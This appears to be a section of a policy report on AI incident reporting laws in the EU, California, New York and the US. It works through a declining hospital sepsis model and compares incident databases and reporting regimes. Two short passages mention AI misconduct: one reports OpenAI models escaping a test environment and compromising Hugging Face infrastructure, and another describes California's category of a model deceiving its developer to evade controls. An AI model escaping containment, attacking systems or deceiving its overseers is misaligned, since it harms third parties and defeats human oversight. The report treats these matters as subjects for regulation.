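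| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to the state | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Annual reports by a new state office |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers, to the FDA; hospitals, to the manufacturer and, for deaths, also the FDA | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurred | 30 days for manufacturers; 10 working days for hospitals | Individual reports, with some details removed |
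| US crash reporting order | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving, to the road safety regulator | Certain crashes while the system was in use or shortly afterwards | 5 days for the most serious | Crash data, with some details removed |

In the AI Act, a provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Under *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it may not investigate in ways that alter the system and could obscure the cause, so a provider that overwrote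 its logs while looking for the fault could break the law.

A hospital or bank that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and then the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives it 24 hours to do so. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the hospital or bank takes over the provider's duties.

Developers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the Act against them. In July 2025, only China and the EU had such mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The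 EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A break-in has a victim who may notice it and complain, unlike a slow loss of accuracy.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and injury or death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth can be reportable before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside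 a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The governor's office said in December 2025 that the 72-hour reporting period would start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because these audits are annual, they can take place even if nobody has noticed a problem, but they will not cover hospitals or small companies that sell models to hospitals.

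The US device rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim on the label. The crash order, as amended in June 2025, covers crashes in which the automated system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, so the company does not have to decide whether the system was at fault.

### Whether Article 73 already applies

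The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postpones the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and contain most of the duties attached to them. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The regulation does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, so Article 73 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

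For regulated products, that date is a year earlier than in the original Act, which had delayed all the corresponding duties until August 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists incident reporting for most of these products as in force since 2 August.

In practice, Article 73 probably binds almost no one yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until the later dates. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that go on the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This includes all high-risk systems now on sale, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duty of hospitals and banks to inform the provider is also in one of the postponed sections.

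The mismatch may be an oversight. The amending law's explanation for the delay mentions missing technical standards and national authorities, but not incident reporting. A vendor could miss the issue by relying on a summary such as the one by the law firm Paul, Weiss, which gives the new dates for high-risk systems without discussing Article 73. Reporting a serious incident now would be the cautious choice, since a regulator could adopt the stricter reading.

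The Commission's guidance does not settle the matter. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but no final version appears to have replaced the draft. Parts of the draft are unfinished. For instance, it has empty brackets where it should give an example of a reportable incident with a medical device.

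### A hospital model that slowly gets worse

Suppose a hospital treats 500 patients with sepsis a year, and its sepsis model's sensitivity gradually falls from 80% to 60% because laboratory data arrive late. Suppose also that patients without an alert are treated later, so 12% of them die, compared with 10% of otherwise similar patients with an alert.

| | Before the decline | After the decline |
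|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 400 | 300 |
| Deaths among them | 40 | 30 |
| Patients without an alert | 100 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 12 | 24 |
| All deaths | 52 | 54 |

The decline causes two extra deaths a year. The yearly total typically varies by about seven by chance, so nobody would notice two more. A doctor also couldn't tell which two patients an alert would have saved. Of every 12 patients who die without an alert, 10 would have died even with one, so the chance that an alert would have saved any given one of the 12 is 17%.

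The decline is a malfunction under the Commission's draft, which lists "significant drops in accuracy" as an example and includes any system that performs worse than its documentation says. But the provider has to report a malfunction only if it leads to one of the serious harms. The draft treats a malfunction as the cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. At 17%, none of the deaths meets that test, although the model almost certainly contributed to some of them. Article 73 itself refers to a "reasonable likelihood" of a link, which could be easier to meet, but somebody would still have to suspect the model and review the patient's records.

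A sepsis model sold in Europe would also normally be a medical device, for which Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft interprets these narrowly, as significant, large-scale interference with rights. The vendor might have to report a loss of accuracy that mainly affected one ethnic group, but only someone who had measured accuracy separately for each group would detect that pattern.

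The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 fits this case better. It counts a deterioration in performance as an incident. Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. A vendor that saw missed cases double from 100 to 200 would probably have to report the increase. To see it, the vendor would need its hospitals to work out afterwards which patients had sepsis and share the counts.

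In the United States, whether a decline in a sepsis model's performance must be reported depends first on whether the model is legally a medical device, and many decision tools in health records are not. If it is a device and its label gives a sensitivity of 80%, a fall to 60% could be a malfunction that the manufacturer must report within 30 days of becoming aware of it, even if no patient is known to have been harmed. The hospital is better placed to notice the fall, but it has to report only deaths and serious injuries, not malfunctions. The manufacturer could also argue that the 80% was measured at other hospitals that defined sepsis differently. Epic made this argument when researchers tested its original model.

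The three state laws would not require a report, because they apply to frontier developers. Even if the vendor had built its product on a frontier model, two extra deaths a year would be far below California's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

A rule like the one for crashes would work better. Hospitals would have to report every sepsis death in which the model was running and gave no alert, whatever the cause. The count would rise from 12 to 24. At one hospital that might be chance, but a rise from 120 to 240 across ten hospitals would not be. The drawback is that an alert would not have prevented most of the reported deaths. A newspaper could truthfully write that 240 patients had died after the model failed to warn anyone, even though alerts would have saved only about 40 of them.

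### What reports about AI devices contain

The FDA has long published reports on medical devices in a database called MAUDE. In 2025, Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues examined the reports on 823 AI devices that the agency had cleared from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports, most of them about a few products. Most of the devices had no reports. These devices may have worked well, or their failures may have gone unnoticed. Babic and colleagues concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing the safety of AI devices.

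The reports often omit the facts needed to judge the AI's role. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on devices that use AI and judged that 108 (25%) might concern the AI, while 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The share of possibly AI-related reports could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%. A report that a monitor "gave a wrong reading" may describe a broken sensor or a bad prediction, and the person who filed it may not know which.

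David Lyell and colleagues (2023) classified the faults in 266 reports from 2015 to 2021. Problems with a device's input data, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of the reported events. Harm occurred in 16% of events, and another 66% involved a hazard that could have caused harm. Mistakes in using a device made up 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the device itself.

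The high share of input problems may reflect how AI devices fail. Missing and late inputs were also associated with lower performance in the hospital systems that Kopanitsa studied. But the reports probably overstate the share of visible faults, because staff can often see that an image is blurred or that a device has rejected it but cannot see that a clear image has received the wrong score. Measuring the size of the overstatement would require checking a random sample of outputs.

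### Public incident databases

Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs. Volunteers and editors collect accounts, mostly news stories, and group those about the same event. The database has recorded well over 1,000 incidents since it opened in 2020. Stanford HAI's AI Index counted 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more on software, using language models to find news articles about harm from AI. It covers many more events than human editors could, but may misclassify an article or count one event twice. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, which caused actual harm, from an AI hazard, which could have. A sepsis model that has become less accurate would count as a hazard before anyone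 had traced a death to it.

Both databases depend on journalists, so they contain many crashes, fake videos and strange chatbot conversations, which have an identifiable victim or a striking picture. Events reported in English are also easier to find. A bank's model that wrongly rejects 2% more applicants will appear only after a lawsuit, an audit or a leak makes it news. The databases are useful for finding examples of what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does or which industry has the most failures.

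A rising number of reports is also hard to interpret. Suppose AI systems in a country's hospitals fail 1,000 times in one year and staff report 10% of the failures. If there are 800 failures the next year and staff report 20%, the number of reports rises from 100 to 160 even though there were fewer failures.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
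| Reports | 100 | 160 |

Reports rise by 60% while failures fall by 20%. Growing use also raises the number of reports. The AI Index figures rose by 55%, but if the use of AI also grew by 55%, the number of recorded incidents per unit of use did not change. The road safety regulator warns that its crash data can make some manufacturers look more dangerous merely because they learn of more crashes. These manufacturers receive data from their cars automatically and hear of nearly every crash, while others depend on customers or the police.

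The mix of reports can help distinguish these explanations. Staff are more likely to report a death than a minor error, so if minor reports double while reported deaths stay level, better reporting is the more likely cause. This comparison works poorly for silent failures, because a death that nobody connects to the AI is not counted in either group.

### Mandatory public reports or confidential voluntary ones

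People who design reporting systems disagree about whether to require public reports or to encourage confidential ones. Supporters of mandatory public reports point out that companies have little reason to report failures voluntarily, and a hospital cannot check its system for a fault it has never heard of.

The FDA's experience with surgical staplers shows that a regulator can receive reports of failures without the people using the devices learning about them. For years the agency let some manufacturers file certain device reports in summaries outside its public database. In 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett reported in Kaiser Health News that the public database showed 84 stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while manufacturers had reported nearly 10,000 malfunctions out of public view. Surgeons who searched the public records would have concluded that problems were rare. The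 FDA ended the programme that year and released millions of the old reports.

The main argument against public reporting is liability, since a report can help an injured patient's lawyer, just as a documented weakness can. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident with a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. The American device rules contain a similar statement. These assurances have limited value because a lawyer can still use the facts in a report. A company may therefore describe an event as vaguely as the law allows, which could partly explain why so many device reports are uninformative.

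A reporting duty that begins only when a company becomes aware of a problem can also discourage it from looking for one. In the sepsis example, a vendor that compares its model's predictions with outcomes every month may find a decline it has to report, which it could avoid by not checking. The AI Act tries to prevent this with Article 72, which requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Article 72 probably has the same practical gap as Article 73 for now, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans.

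Confidential reporting can encourage fuller accounts, as it has in aviation, and people may use it for near misses that no law would require them to report. But participation is voluntary, so a company with a serious problem may stay out, and an analyst cannot tell whether a company that reports nothing is safe. Anonymity is also harder to preserve in a small industry. California will publish anonymised summaries, but few companies train frontier models, so a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company it describes.

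Workload is an argument against any broad duty to report. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 330,000 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 200 people. The Commission's draft restricts reports to serious incidents partly to spare authorities information they don't need to act on. Companies also face extra work when laws overlap. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, for example, an operator of essential services must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. The draft tries to limit duplication by requiring many such organisations to report only breaches of fundamental rights again under the AI Act.

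A country can have both a regulator that receives mandatory reports of serious harm and a separate body that collects confidential reports of near misses. Publishing the mandatory reports in a standard form, with the software version and the type of fault, would let other hospitals look for the same problem. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common format with 29 items, seven of them mandatory, which would at least make reports from different countries comparable.

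Neither system would catch the sepsis model's decline if nobody had measured it. A regulator could instead require hospitals to report results on a schedule. Twice a year, for example, each hospital could check a random sample of patients who had no alert and report how many cases the model missed. With enough patients in the combined samples, the regulator could see sensitivity fall from 80% to 60% even if nobody had connected the model to a death. Hospitals would have to pay for the checks, and their figures would be hard to compare if they defined sepsis differently. None of the laws in the table requires hospitals to run and report such checks.
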